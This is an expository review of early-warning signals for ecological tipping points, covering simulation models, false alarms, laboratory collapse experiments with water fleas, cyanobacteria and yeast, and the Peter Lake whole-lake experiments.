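dJ/dt = A − J/(1 + J²) − 0.05J

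dA/dt = J/(1 + J²) − 0.1A − AP

dP/dt = AP − qP

The term J/(1 + J²) is the rate at which juveniles mature, which falls when they are crowded. Predators limit the number of adults and therefore the number of births. This keeps juveniles sparse enough to mature quickly and become food for the predators. This feedback weakens as q rises and fails at q = 0.553, where predator density drops from about 0.8 to about 0.1.

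Boerlijst and colleagues raised q towards that value in steps of 0.001 and simulated 60,000 time units at each step, so a shortage of data cannot explain their results. They added noise by randomly varying the death rates. Whichever death rates they varied, adults and predators showed no warning, although the predators were about to collapse. Juveniles showed a warning only when the noise affected them alone or affected each group independently. When it affected adults alone, or all three groups in step, as a harsh winter might, no population showed a warning and autocorrelation fell in all three.

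This happens because a system near a fold recovers slowly from displacement in only one direction, and here that direction consists almost entirely of juveniles. Predators multiply when adult density A is above q and decline when it is below, which soon brings A back to q. Solving the equations at the threshold shows that a slowly recovering displacement of 1 in juvenile density goes with a change of only 0.09 in predator density and none in adult density, so the slow recovery is hardly noticeable in predator counts.

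The noise also has to push the system in the slow direction, which random deaths among adults do not do. A harsh winter kills juveniles, but it also kills predators, which lets more adults survive to breed. The two effects nearly cancel, so by the same equations a harsh winter moves the system only about a tenth as far in the slow direction as the juvenile deaths alone would.

Boerlijst and colleagues also found no warning signal in juvenile and adult consumers in a more detailed published model, and concluded that ecologists should give up the idea of universal early-warning signals. They left open how common collapses without warning are, but noted that fisheries often monitor only older fish, which are the wrong part of the population to monitor in their main example.

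### Choosing what to measure

A researcher could record every variable in a three-variable model, but an ocean model may have a million, and searching them all for rising variance would turn up many by chance. Lohmann and Gottwald (2025), in *Choosing observables that capture critical slowing down before tipping points*, propose a way to construct the right variable, or observable, from the data.

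The method treats each recorded state of the system as a point and links points according to how similar they are. It then considers a random walk between similar points and finds the pattern of differences across the points that the walk takes longest to even out. Near a tipping point, this pattern should follow the direction in which the system recovers slowly. The pattern's value in each state becomes the new observable, and the researcher checks whether the variance of this observable was lower in older data.

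In a test system with two variables, x and y, the forecast depended on the observable used. Extrapolating the early trend in y gave a tipping date that was far too late. The difference x − y gave no sign of tipping, while the sum x + y gave an accurate date once the data came from close enough to the threshold. The constructed observable was the most accurate, even with data from far from the threshold.

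Lohmann and Gottwald then applied the method to a global ocean model in which the Atlantic's overturning currents collapse when enough meltwater flows in. They ran the model for 33,000 years at each of four meltwater levels and summarised its state in 83 variables. The best single variable was the salinity of the deep North Atlantic, whose variance rose 12-fold from the lowest meltwater level to the highest. Over the same range, the variance of an observable built from the whole pattern of deep-ocean salinity rose 21-fold.

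However, the method found this pattern late. At the two lowest meltwater levels, the leading pattern was a slow change in deep-ocean density unconnected with the collapse. The pattern connected with the collapse ranked second at the third level and first only at the last, just short of the tipping point. Lohmann and Gottwald acknowledge that the method could therefore miss transitions or raise false alarms. It also depends on natural fluctuations in the slow direction, so it would be of little use for the predators and prey when the noise affects only adults.

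### A population that recovers faster before it collapses

*Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus, Gelbaum and Watson, 2019) describes a population in which the signal is reversed, whereas in the earlier examples it was absent, mixed or hidden. The species has an Allee effect, meaning its numbers shrink once they fall below a threshold, for instance because the animals depend on cooperation. A competitor gradually takes over its territory.

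In a territory of size β, the population has a stable level of 2.5β and an extinction threshold of 1.5β. Halving the territory therefore halves the distance between them. It also doubles the recovery rate, k, because the hollow in which the population sits becomes narrower and steeper. The variance is s²/(2k), so it halves, which makes a typical fluctuation about 30 per cent smaller. But the threshold is 50 per cent closer, so the population is in more danger than before.

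In 5,000 simulated runs, average variance and autocorrelation both fell by more than half as the territory shrank, yet every population died out within 871 units of time. The usual warning signal is a rise in both measures, so anyone relying on it would have concluded that the species was becoming safer.

Titus and colleagues also give a general rule that if a hollow becomes half as wide but stays equally deep, the chance of escape within one year rises to what it used to be within four years. If the hollow also becomes deeper, the system may be safer, and the falling indicators would be a false alarm if taken as a warning.

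Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes conclude that researchers should either test for trends in both directions or use a model of the particular system to predict the direction. Testing both ways would catch the shrinking population, but it would also raise an alarm for a system that is recovering well. Using a model avoids this problem, but it means giving up on a single alarm that works without knowledge of the particular system.

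### Slowing down with no tipping point ahead

The grazing model can also produce a false alarm. It has a fold only if K is more than about 5.2 times h. If K is 5 instead of 10, biomass falls steeply around c = 1.5 but never jumps, and it returns along the same path when grazing eases. Yet the recovery rate drops from 0.54 at c = 1 to a minimum of about 0.02 at c = 1.51, which is lower than the original model's rate at c = 2.6, just before it collapses.

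Kéfi and colleagues made this point in 2013 with a similar model, which Boettiger and colleagues reproduce. In the model, variance and autocorrelation rise smoothly to a maximum and then decline, whereas before a fold they rise to a sharp peak. The two patterns are easy to tell apart once the whole curve is known, but someone monitoring the system has only the rising part.

Wagner and Eisenman (2015), in *False alarms*, simulated an ocean-covered planet with seasons and weather-like noise, and warmed it until the Arctic lost its sea ice. September ice area declined steadily to zero, without a bifurcation or any acceleration. Its autocorrelation still rose markedly as the ice neared zero, while its variance fell.

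As open water replaces ice in the model, autocorrelation rises and variance falls because water has a larger heat capacity. In a simplified version of the model, water takes about five years to adjust to a disturbance and ice about one year, so the autocorrelation between annual measurements rises from exp(−1), or 0.37, to exp(−1/5), or 0.82. A random burst of heat warms the water only a fifth as much as the ice, which divides the variance by 25. Slower recovery multiplies it by five, so the variance falls to a fifth of its original value.

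An alarm that required both indicators to rise would not have gone off here, so Wagner and Eisenman added an example in which both rise as a planet cools, even though the planet could reach a bifurcation only at absolute zero. A cooler planet loses less additional heat for each degree that it warms, so its temperature recovers more slowly. The recovery rate is proportional to the cube of absolute temperature, so cooling from 15 to −13 °C reduces it by about a quarter.

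The full model also gave a correct warning when Wagner and Eisenman cooled it instead of warming it. Variance and autocorrelation both rose before ice abruptly covered the whole planet. Autocorrelation therefore rose under both warming and cooling, but for different reasons.

Other false alarms are easier to remove. In *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, Jäger and Füllsack (2019) added two kinds of noise to each of twelve simple curves of growth and decay, such as straight lines, parabolas and exponentials. None of the 24 resulting series contained a tipping point, but the standard deviation and autocorrelation both rose in 11 of them.

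Their parabola climbs from 0 to 1 over 10,000 steps, with noise of standard deviation 0.01 and windows of 500 steps. In the first window the curve is almost flat, so nearly all the variation is noise and the autocorrelation is about zero. In the last window the curve climbs by almost 0.1, which raises the standard deviation to about 0.03 and the autocorrelation to about 0.9. A straight line does not cause these increases, because it climbs equally far in every window.

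Jäger and Füllsack tried three methods of detrending, and each removed all 11 false signals. Detrending also removed an apparent warning from the record of global surface temperature, which curves upwards in much the same way. But it would not help with the smooth grazing model or the sea ice, where the fluctuations themselves slow down.

### Chance collapses and the prosecutor's fallacy

In theory, variance and autocorrelation do not rise before noise-induced tipping, in which a system collapses by chance. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) examined the effect of looking only at the cases that collapsed.

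One study simulated a population with an Allee effect and kept its birth and death parameters constant, so that no bifurcation was approaching. Each run lasted 50,000 time units, with a measurement every 50. The population collapsed by chance in 266 runs, though the paper gives the total number of runs as 1,000 in one place and 20,000 in another. For each of the 266, the study used the 500 measurements before the collapse to calculate variance and autocorrelation in windows of 250 measurements.

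Among the chance collapses, Kendall's tau tended to be higher for both indicators than in the full set of runs. Many of these collapses therefore appeared to have a warning. Boettiger and Hastings found the same bias in a second model, where the population has two stable levels, both above zero.

The bias comes from the rapid run of losses that such a collapse requires. The population needs this run to reach the threshold because it is constantly pulled back towards its stable level, and the pull at first gets stronger as it moves away. During the run, each value is close to the one before, which raises the autocorrelation, and far from the average, which raises the variance. Both indicators therefore increase at the end of the record, where the run occurs. The effect may be too small to notice if measurements are too infrequent to catch the run, or if the window is much longer than the run.

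Boettiger and Hastings argue that these cases should not count as successes, even though a collapse followed. A collapse was still unlikely when a forecast would have been made, because the population was being pulled strongly back to its stable level. Cutting the record off before the final run would remove the bias, but nobody knows where to cut without a model of the system. If a bifurcation were approaching, the cut could also remove part of the true signal.

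The fallacy gets its name from court cases such as *People v. Collins*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1968. An expert witness had calculated that a randomly chosen person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the victim's description, and the lower court convicted a man who did match. But several people in a large population may fit a description, so the chance that an innocent person would match is not the chance that a matching person is innocent. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction.

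Studies of historical collapses can go wrong in the same way. Suppose 1,000 lakes are stable, each with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing during the period on record, and another 10 are deteriorating and certain to collapse. About half of the 20 or so collapses on record will come from stable lakes. Some of those will show rising indicators for the reason just described, and a researcher who studies only collapses will count them as evidence that the method works.

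The usual surrogate data do not correct for this bias, because they imitate stable systems that were not selected for having collapsed. A fairer comparison would use simulated stable systems that also end in a chance collapse. Boettiger and Hastings had more success with the model-fitting approach from the previous section. It found no significant approach to a bifurcation in any of the 266 cases, though they caution that it may still be affected by the bias. Experiments with replicates avoid the problem, because the researchers decide which systems to include before any collapse.

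### What a simulation can establish

These models show that a collapse can occur without a warning and that a warning can occur without a collapse. The directions of the two trends also do not identify a tipping point, because each of the three combinations in this table occurs both with and without one.

| Trend in the indicators | Collapse follows | No collapse follows |
|---|---|---|
| Both rise | Grazed population with K = 10 | Grazed population with K = 5; cooling planet |
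| Autocorrelation rises, variance falls | Schreiber's chaotic prey | September sea-ice area under warming |
| Both fall | Population losing its territory | Sea-ice volume under warming |

The models do not show how often each case occurs in nature. Researchers built several of them to make a method fail, while others chose the fold because the theory works there. Dakos and colleagues gave the grazing model parameter values typical of the literature, which do not describe any particular pasture. Only measurements of a real pasture can show whether it behaves like the model with K = 10 or with K = 5.

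A successful simulation shows that a signal can appear under the stated conditions, usually with more data and less noise than fieldwork provides. Boettiger and colleagues cite work by Perretti and Munch (2012) in which signals based on slowing down often failed at noise levels common in field data. They argue that researchers need evidence of a fold bifurcation in the system itself before they rely on slowing down as a warning. Researchers can get this evidence in simple laboratory systems by changing the conditions and observing the response, but this is impractical in most natural systems.

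## Laboratory populations driven to collapse

In a laboratory, researchers can drive a population to collapse and repeat the experiment many times. They know what the stress is because they apply it. They can also keep some populations in constant conditions as controls, and any warning from a control is a false alarm. These experiments also avoid the prosecutor's fallacy.

Replicates also make the indicators easier to compute. In theory, variance and autocorrelation rise across many copies of the same system, and Boettiger and Hastings point out that a sliding window is only a substitute for the copies a field researcher lacks. With 50 replicate populations, a researcher can calculate the variance across all 50 on a single day, and the autocorrelation by comparing each population's deviation from the average on one day with its deviation on the next. The researcher doesn't have to choose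 a window, and subtracting each day's average removes the trend.

### Starved water fleas

Drake and Griffen (2010), in *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*, gradually cut the food supply of some populations of the water flea *Daphnia magna* and kept control populations in constant conditions. The expected threshold is a transcritical bifurcation, reached when there is too little food for births to keep up with deaths. The indicators were autocorrelation, skewness, the correlation between neighbouring parts of a population's habitat, and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average). All four gave evidence of the approaching threshold, as early as 110 days (about eight generations) beforehand. The controls did not show these patterns.

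This success applies to the groups as a whole. Boettiger (2011), in *Warning Signals in Ecological Systems*, an open research notebook, notes that the main results pool 30 starved populations and 30 controls. The paper's supplement classifies the populations one at a time, each from 16 counts taken roughly a week apart, and almost every population is classified as giving no warning. The coefficient of variation detected a collapsing population about two times in three, and the other indicators did worse than chance. These figures fit the poor result that Boettiger and Hastings later got for the trend in variance.

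The controls helped Drake and Griffen detect the signals as well as count false alarms. The populations were still settling down when the food began to fall, and they found that this made the signals harder to detect unless they compared the starved populations with the controls. Someone watching a single wild population has no such comparison, and may not know how it fluctuated before conditions began to worsen.

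### Cyanobacteria that shade one another

Cyanobacteria need light, but too much damages their photosynthetic machinery. A dense population can withstand strong light because the cells shade one another. If the light gets too strong for the shade to protect them, some cells are lost, the rest receive more light, and the population collapses. Van der Bolt and van Nes (2021), in *Understanding the critical rate of environmental change for ecosystems*, describe this feedback, which gives the population a fold bifurcation at a critical light level.

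Veraart, Faassen and colleagues (2012), in *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, used the feedback to measure slowing down directly. They disturbed a cyanobacterial population slightly at different light levels and observed how fast it recovered. Recovery became slower as the light approached the critical level, over a wide range of conditions. Autocorrelation in the population's small natural fluctuations also rose, which supports using it to monitor systems that nobody can disturb. However, random variation made it impossible to predict when the population would tip, so Veraart and colleagues suggest using the indicators to rank systems from resilient to fragile.

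The same feedback can cause a collapse without a bifurcation. Van der Bolt and van Nes modelled a thin population adapted to weak light, then increased the light eightfold. If the increase took more than about two weeks, the population grew dense enough to shade itself and survived. If the increase was slightly faster, the population collapsed, although the light had not passed the fold bifurcation. This is rate-induced tipping, and whether it happens depends on how quickly the cells can multiply.

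Living things can also change in ways a model leaves out. In *Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population* (2015), Faassen, Veraart and colleagues found that light-stressed cyanobacteria showed hysteresis, as the theory predicts. But the cells adapted to strong light during the experiment and avoided the predicted extinction, so a warning based on the original model would have been a false alarm.

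### Yeast that has to cooperate

In *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) criticize the water flea and cyanobacteria experiments for not locating their tipping points directly. They set out to map a fold before testing the indicators on it.

Dai and colleagues used baker's yeast, which breaks down sucrose outside its cells, so each cell can use sugar released by its neighbours. Yeast therefore grows about 40 per cent faster at medium density than when it is sparse. Every day, they moved a small fraction of each population into fresh sucrose solution and discarded the rest. At a dilution factor of 750, for example, they kept one cell in 750, so the population had to multiply 750-fold by the next day to return to its previous size.

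A later model of this yeast, in Dai, Korolev and Gore (2015), *Relation between stability and resilience determines the performance of early warning signals*, shows how cooperation can make survival depend on population density. After each daily transfer, the cells wait about 3 hours and then grow for 20 hours, at a rate of 0.3 per hour when sparse and up to 0.4 when denser. A sparse population therefore multiplies about 400-fold in a day (exp(0.3 × 20) ≈ 400). At the faster rate it could multiply about 3,000-fold if crowding did not stop it first. With a dilution factor of 250, even a sparse population grows. At 750, a sparse population shrinks every day until it dies out, but a dense one reaches the faster growth rate early enough to survive.

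Dai and colleagues mapped the fold by starting populations at many different densities and comparing each day's density with the next. A population whose density did not change was at a stable or an unstable state. They repeated this for eight dilution factors. At 250, every population survived, while from 500 to 1,600, survival depended on starting above a critical density. As the dilution factor rose, the stable density fell and the critical density rose until the two met at a dilution factor of about 1,600, beyond which every population collapsed.

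They then tested the indicators by holding populations at fixed dilution factors, waiting for them to settle, and following at least 46 replicates for five days at each factor. The standard deviation and coefficient of variation began to rise substantially at a factor of about 1,000. Close to the fold, the standard deviation had more than doubled and the coefficient of variation had more than quadrupled. The coefficient of variation rises faster partly because the average population is falling, which an observer could see without any theory. The autocorrelation time, or how long a deviation typically lasts, grew from under two days to over a week at factors above 1,200. This corresponds to a rise in the day-to-day (lag-1) autocorrelation from below about 0.6 to nearly 0.9. Skewness showed no consistent change, and simulations suggested that any change would have been undetectable with this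 many replicates. *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions* later reproduced the trends from the same data.

Conditions were constant in each test, so the lead is measured in dilution factor and cannot be converted into days. The warning also came after populations had become vulnerable to a brief shock. In a separate test, Dai and colleagues added a heavy dose of salt for one day at four dilution factors between 250 and 825. Populations at the lower factors recovered, but those at the higher factors died out, including at 825, where the fluctuations had not yet begun to grow noticeably.

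*Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* describes another yeast experiment, which approached the threshold from the opposite direction, by lowering the dilution factor. At dilution factors of 1,800, 1,700 and 1,600, the researchers disturbed the populations and measured the recovery rate at each density. Recovery was slowest at about 39,000 cells per microlitre, and slowed further as the dilution factor fell. From this they forecast that the population would jump to at least that density once the dilution factor fell far enough. Tracking recovery from a large disturbance can therefore give information about a state the system has not yet reached, which variance alone cannot provide.

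### The same yeast under different stresses

In 2015, Dai, Korolev and Gore made conditions worse for yeast populations day by day, as a real environment might. In one experiment they raised the dilution factor by 10 per cent a day, and the yeast passed its tipping point on about day 16. In the other they cut the sucrose by 20 per cent a day, and the yeast reached its tipping point on about day 20. Each analysis compared 20 replicates with populations in constant conditions.

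Under rising dilution, the coefficient of variation and autocorrelation time both increased substantially at least three days before the tipping point, while the controls showed no trend. Three days is about 30 generations of yeast, but less than the time a disturbance takes to fade near the fold. Under falling sucrose the signals were weaker. Kendall's tau, which measures the trend over time, was 0.71 with dilution and 0.59 with sucrose for the coefficient of variation, both statistically significant. For autocorrelation time, the other standard indicator, it was only 0.27 and 0.09, and neither was significant, even though the experiments had replicates and a known fold.

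The difference remained when Dai and colleagues repeated the measurements under constant conditions, so the speed of the two experiments does not fully explain it. They explain it by separating two properties that are often both called "resilience". They use "stability" for the recovery rate after a small disturbance and "resilience" for the width of the basin, measured here as the number of cells a population can lose before it falls to the critical density. Variance and autocorrelation depend on the recovery rate, but surviving a large shock depends on the width.

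In the simple fold equation from the first section, both quantities equal 2√m, so they shrink together. Further from a fold, they don't have to shrink together. On a graph with basin width on the horizontal axis and recovery rate on the vertical axis, a healthy population starts at the top right, and the fold is at the bottom left, where both are zero. Every stress that leads to the fold moves the population to that corner, but the path can sag below the diagonal or bulge above it. The table gives an invented example of each. The recovery rate falls with the square of the width on the sagging path, and with its square root on the bulging path.

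| Basin width left | Recovery rate, sagging path | Variance, sagging path | Recovery rate, bulging path | Variance, bulging path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1× | 100% | 1× |
| 75% | 56% | 1.8× | 87% | 1.2× |
| 50% | 25% | 4× | 71% | 1.4× |
| 25% | 6% | 16× | 50% | 2× |

Two populations that have each lost half the width of their basin of attraction are equally vulnerable to a shock of a given size, but their warning signals can differ. The signal is strong if recovery from small disturbances has slowed a lot, and very weak if it has slowed only a little. Dai and colleagues measured recovery speed and basin width in yeast under three stresses. For the same loss of width, recovery slowed most under dilution, less under salt, and least under falling sucrose. The strength of the warning indicators followed the same order.

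The signal can reverse when one stress eases while another worsens. In the team's model, the dilution factor eases from 1,000 to 600 while the maximum population the food can support falls by 70 per cent. Solving the model's equations shows that the largest loss a population can survive drops from about 79,000 to 34,000 cells per microlitre. The recovery rate rises from about 0.45 to 0.8 per day, and lag-1 autocorrelation falls from 0.64 to 0.44. The population becomes more fragile, but the indicators change as if it were becoming more resilient, as they did for the simulated species losing its territory. Dai and colleagues expect this problem in cases such as an animal whose habitat keeps shrinking while people hunt it less.

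### Tests with other organisms and other measurements

Several teams have combined measurements of individuals with population counts. Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, fed a single-celled predator, *Didinium*, about 300 prey a day for 18 days, then changed the supply in four ways. Combining body size with the usual indicators improved the prediction of collapse. Cerini, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment*, tracked individuals of another single-celled organism, *Paramecium*, as they gradually added a pollutant. They expected behaviour to change first, then body form, then numbers. The populations responded in a predictable sequence that included slower movement. Such measurements may give earlier warnings, but they are less general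 than slowing down because they require knowing how a particular organism responds to stress.

Tests involving warming have been less encouraging. Jarvis, McCann and colleagues (2016), in *Early warning signals detect critical impacts of experimental warming*, found slowing down near a temperature threshold that they had tested experimentally, but the slowing was in a model built from measured growth rates. Jarvis-Cross, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic*, tested the signals on a real parasite outbreak and found that they did not predict it. Earlier studies had mostly reported signals of epidemics when the researchers already knew that an outbreak had occurred.

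### From the flask to the field

Boettiger and colleagues regard the yeast and cyanobacteria experiments as among the best demonstrations that folds occur in living systems and that reliable detection is possible, given enough data, replicates and controls. But only the yeast team had mapped its fold experimentally, which required starting many populations at densities too low to survive, and nobody can do that with a fish stock. The water flea experiment also supports the theory that the signals can appear before a threshold that is not a fold.

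Researchers can measure recovery directly in some wild systems, but the same uncertainty remains. In *Evidence for ‘critical slowing down’ in seagrass*, researchers cleared patches of one and nine square metres in tidal meadows in Mauritania. Seagrass recovered six times more slowly high on the shore, where it dries out more, than lower down. This is consistent with critical slowing down, but plants short of water may grow more slowly whether or not there is a tipping point.

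The water fleas and yeast kept in constant conditions gave no warning as groups, so ordinary fluctuations alone did not produce the signal. But every stressed group was approaching a threshold. Neither experiment included populations that would decline smoothly under growing stress, like the grazed population with K = 5 in the previous section. A manager who already knows that a lake or fishery is under stress needs to tell whether it is approaching a threshold or will decline smoothly.

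Sampling differs even more. Laboratory researchers can avoid most of the problems described in *Data gaps and outliers distort critical-slowing-down-based resilience indicators*, and the 2012 yeast experiment had at least 184 pairs of successive daily measurements at each dilution factor. A single population would have to stay in constant conditions for about six months to provide that many pairs. At roughly ten doublings a day, that is some 1,800 generations, and the yeast might well adapt in that time. For a fish with a generation time of five years, a warning eight generations ahead, as in the water fleas, would come 40 years ahead. Annual counts over that period would provide two separate windows of 20 points, too few to reliably detect even a rise in autocorrelation from 0.3 to 0.7.

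## Peter Lake and the experiments on whole ecosystems

Peter Lake and Paul Lake, in the Upper Peninsula of Michigan, are separated by an earthen dike. They have similar shapes and water chemistry and the same weather. Ecologists can alter Peter, leave Paul alone as a reference, and attribute any change that appears in both to the weather. They can then test early-warning signals amid storms, seasons and many interacting species, while still controlling what pushes the lake toward a tipping point.

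### Turning over a food web

In early 2008, small fish such as minnows and sunfish dominated Peter Lake, which held only about 39 largemouth bass. Paul Lake held at least 200 adult bass. Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, 2011) gave Peter Lake a food web like Paul Lake's by adding 12 bass in July 2008, 15 in June 2009 and 15 more that July.

Seekell (2023), a member of the team, attributes the tipping point to a feedback between bass and sunfish. Small fish eat some of the newly hatched bass, which helps keep bass scarce. Once there are enough adult bass to reduce the number of small fish, more young bass survive and reduce the number of small fish further.

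Bass also affect the algae. They eat small fish or frighten them into the shallows, leaving fewer in open water to eat zooplankton, the tiny drifting animals that graze on algae. Larger water fleas then come to dominate the zooplankton and eat more algae. Ecologists call this chain of effects a trophic cascade. Carpenter and colleagues expected zooplankton and algae to rise and fall repeatedly during the lake's transition.

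The bass bred in 2009, and by late August Peter held about 1,300 young bass, which ate plankton at first and fish as they grew. By mid-August 2010, Peter was similar to Paul in its small fish, zooplankton and chlorophyll, the green pigment the team used to measure algae.

From late May to early September each year, the team trapped small fish, netted zooplankton and measured chlorophyll every day in both lakes. Floating sensors also recorded chlorophyll every five minutes. The team computed each day's indicators from the daily chlorophyll values of the previous 28 days, so they used only data that a lake manager would have had at the time. Indicators computed from fewer than about 20 days of data were noisy.

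### Signals during the changeover

The variance of chlorophyll in Peter Lake was high for most of the summer of 2009 and early in the summer of 2010, at times far above that in Paul Lake. Autocorrelation was close to 1 from about the end of June to early August 2009, and again until late July 2010. Skewness also reached high values in 2009, and in the five-minute data slow fluctuations grew stronger relative to fast ones. There were no warning signals in Paul Lake. The rise in autocorrelation began about 13 months before the two lakes became similar, and Seekell puts the longest lead time at a year and a half.

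Some of these indicators overlap. For example, the team also found a recovery rate close to zero, but they calculated it as one minus the slope of each day's value against the previous day's, which is nearly the same as one minus the autocorrelation.

Two checks make a coincidence less likely. In each of the three years before the experiment, chlorophyll varied less in Peter than in Paul, relative to its average. The team also tested whether linear processes could explain the data, since these can produce autocorrelation and bursts of variance by themselves. They fitted linear models with both features and found a pattern the models did not explain in Peter (p = 0.011) but not in Paul (p = 0.184). This is evidence of nonlinear behaviour in Peter, but a nonlinear system need not have a tipping point, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know the mechanism.

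The lead time is harder to interpret because it is measured to the end of the transition, and nobody knows when the transition became inevitable. Carpenter and colleagues write that the signals were discernible while the transition was under way, and their model had predicted signals from the first addition of bass until the new food web settled. The signals may therefore have been fluctuations caused by the transition itself. The published method has no step for removing trends, so a slow swing in algae could have raised both indicators on its own. A sign that a change has begun can still help a manager who has time to reverse it, but this experiment did not test reversal.

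Paul is also a limited control. It can help identify the effects of a storm that hit both lakes, but not those of a disturbance confined to Peter, such as 1,300 young bass starting to eat zooplankton. The team could have ruled out such effects only with another lake that was disturbed as strongly but was not approaching a threshold. The yeast experiments lacked such a comparison too.

In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter presented the result as a validated warning system, but said it required intense and continuous monitoring. "Validated" is too strong, because one transition in one lake cannot give an error rate. Carpenter and colleagues were more careful in the paper, where they say they designed the experiment to maximise the chance of detecting a warning.

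### A warning used as a stopping rule

The next experiment tested whether people could act on a warning in time. *Reversal of a Cyanobacterial Bloom in Response to Early Warnings* (2017) describes how a team led by Michael Pace gradually added nutrients to Peter Lake to cause a bloom of cyanobacteria. They added none to Paul Lake and enriched a third lake, Tuesday Lake, throughout the experiment. They stopped enriching Peter when its indicators crossed boundaries they had set in advance.

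Code that the same research group published for a later experiment, *R/quickest_detection.R*, shows how a boundary of this kind can work. Each day, the program calculates the standard deviation of a variable over the previous 21 days in both lakes. The difference between the lakes, divided by the combined uncertainty of the two estimates, is z. The program then compares two hypotheses: that the lakes are equally variable, and that the enriched lake is more variable by two units of z. With normally distributed errors, the day's evidence for the second hypothesis over the first is

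Λ = exp(2z − 2)

A running score R combines the evidence from successive days:

R(today) = (1 + R(yesterday)) × Λ

The alarm goes off when R exceeds 10 million, and the score then returns to zero. The table gives the time until the alarm goes off if z stays constant.

| Excess variability, z | Daily factor, Λ | Days until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | Never |
| 1 | 1 | 10 million |
| 1.5 | 2.7 | 16 |
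| 2 | 7.4 | 8 |
| 3 | 55 | 5 |

A single unusual day therefore sets off the alarm only if it is extreme. But because the windows overlap, one large swing confined to the enriched lake can keep z high for three weeks, and the score counts each of those days as new evidence.

After the nutrient additions stopped, algal pigments, dissolved oxygen and pH in Peter fell rapidly to levels similar to those in Paul. Growing algae release oxygen and take up carbon dioxide, which raises the pH. Tuesday Lake had a large bloom. The University of Virginia reported that the warnings came more than two weeks before the bloom.

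This was a harder test than the first experiment in one respect, because the team had fixed the boundaries beforehand and could not choose them to suit the outcome. The alarms also came early enough for the team to act, although switching off their own nutrient supply was much easier than persuading hundreds of farmers to use less fertiliser.

### Why one reversal is weak evidence

Once the nutrient additions stopped, nobody could observe whether Peter Lake would have had a large bloom if they had continued. The alarm may have been correct, or it may have been false. The same uncertainty remains whenever people intervene after a warning and the predicted change does not occur.

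Tuesday Lake provides some of the missing evidence, because it shows that continued enrichment could cause a large bloom in that summer's weather. But its comparison with Peter Lake is limited, because Tuesday's water is stained brown, which changes how much light reaches the algae, and the team had only one lake of each kind.

The fall in algae also has a simpler explanation than an averted tipping point: algae grow when nutrients are added and decline when the nutrients run out. If Peter had already passed a fold bifurcation, the murky state should have persisted for some time after the additions stopped. The quick recovery suggests that Peter had not passed one, but it fits equally well with a lake that has no fold. In either case, stopping the additions on a random date might have worked just as well as waiting for the alarm.

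Another reason to doubt the word "averted" is that the lake recovered from the early part of a bloom, which is useful but different from preventing one. The paper's title refers to the reversal of a bloom, and the team states in the abstract that it caused one. In slides published by the Iowa Department of Agriculture, Wilkinson, who worked on the experiments, wrote that the lake "recovered and did not stay in the bloom state".

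In a fuller test, researchers would add nutrients to many lakes and, after an alarm, stop adding them in a randomly chosen half. The lakes where they continued would show how often a bloom follows an alarm, and comparing the two halves would show how much stopping helps. In a further group, they would stop on a fixed date regardless of the indicators, to test whether waiting for an alarm has any benefit. Researchers could do this with small experimental lakes, but a town is unlikely to let its reservoir bloom as a control.

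Pace's team did not recommend relying on alarms. They considered it safer to keep excess nutrients out of lakes in the first place.

### More summers and the first error rates

*Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* (Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) reported on six enrichments, counting each lake in each summer separately. Five led to blooms. In all but one case, at least one indicator gave a signal before the peak, and more signals preceded larger blooms. The full account appeared as *Early warning signals precede cyanobacterial blooms in multiple whole-lake experiments* (2018). *Lake Experiments to Test Early Warnings of Resilience Loss* (Pace, 2017) likewise noted that there were few alarms for weak blooms.

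"At least one indicator" is an easy standard to meet because each extra indicator, like each extra choice of window or bandwidth, adds another chance of a false signal. A signal before the bloom's peak may still come after the bloom has started.

The enrichment that produced no bloom also weakens the evidence from the reversal in Peter Lake. If an enriched lake has roughly a one-in-six chance of not blooming, a useless intervention would appear to succeed one time in six. Three successes out of three would happen by chance only once in 216 times, so even a few more reversals would considerably strengthen the case that the intervention works.

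These experiments did not show how often the warning signals appear when no bloom is coming. In a conference abstract, *Evaluating Temporal and Spatial Early Warning Statistics of Algal Blooms*, Buelo, Pace and colleagues point out that earlier field tests had concentrated on systems known to be approaching a bloom. They fertilised Peter Lake again, which caused a large bloom, a crash and then a smaller bloom. They combined these data with data from past experiments, including summers without added nutrients, for a total of 18 lake-years.

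*Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics* (Buelo, Pace and colleagues, 2022) reports results for chlorophyll, dissolved oxygen, pH and a pigment specific to cyanobacteria. The standard deviation gave alarms 2.5 to 8.3 times as often when a lake was being pushed towards a bloom as when it was not. Autocorrelation gave far fewer alarms, and its true alarms were not more frequent than its false ones for any variable.

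These rates are alarms per day, not the share of blooms detected. The code counts an alarm as true if it occurs after fertilisation starts and before the bloom starts. If a fertilised lake has no recorded bloom, its alarms still count as true. A true alarm therefore means that the lake was being fertilised, not necessarily that a bloom was coming.

The ratios can go into the odds calculation from the section on false alarms. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a lake is being pushed towards a bloom, an alarm raises it to 22 per cent with the weakest of the four variables and to 48 per cent with the strongest. Even the best alarm would then be wrong slightly more often than right. Such an alarm may justify extra water tests, but probably not closing a reservoir.

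The false alarms also show that overlapping windows matter in practice. If each day's evidence were independent, the scoring rule would give a false alarm at most once every 10 million days on average, or about once every 27,000 years, but Buelo and colleagues had false alarms within 18 lake-years.

The team also measured how conditions varied across the lake's surface, since theory predicts that before a tipping point, differences between places should grow and neighbouring places should become more alike. These spatial statistics gave little or no warning. They varied widely from one survey to the next, and the values for the two lakes often overlapped. An earlier enrichment experiment, run by several of the same people, had found clear spatial signals before a bloom and none in the reference lake (Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017, *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*).

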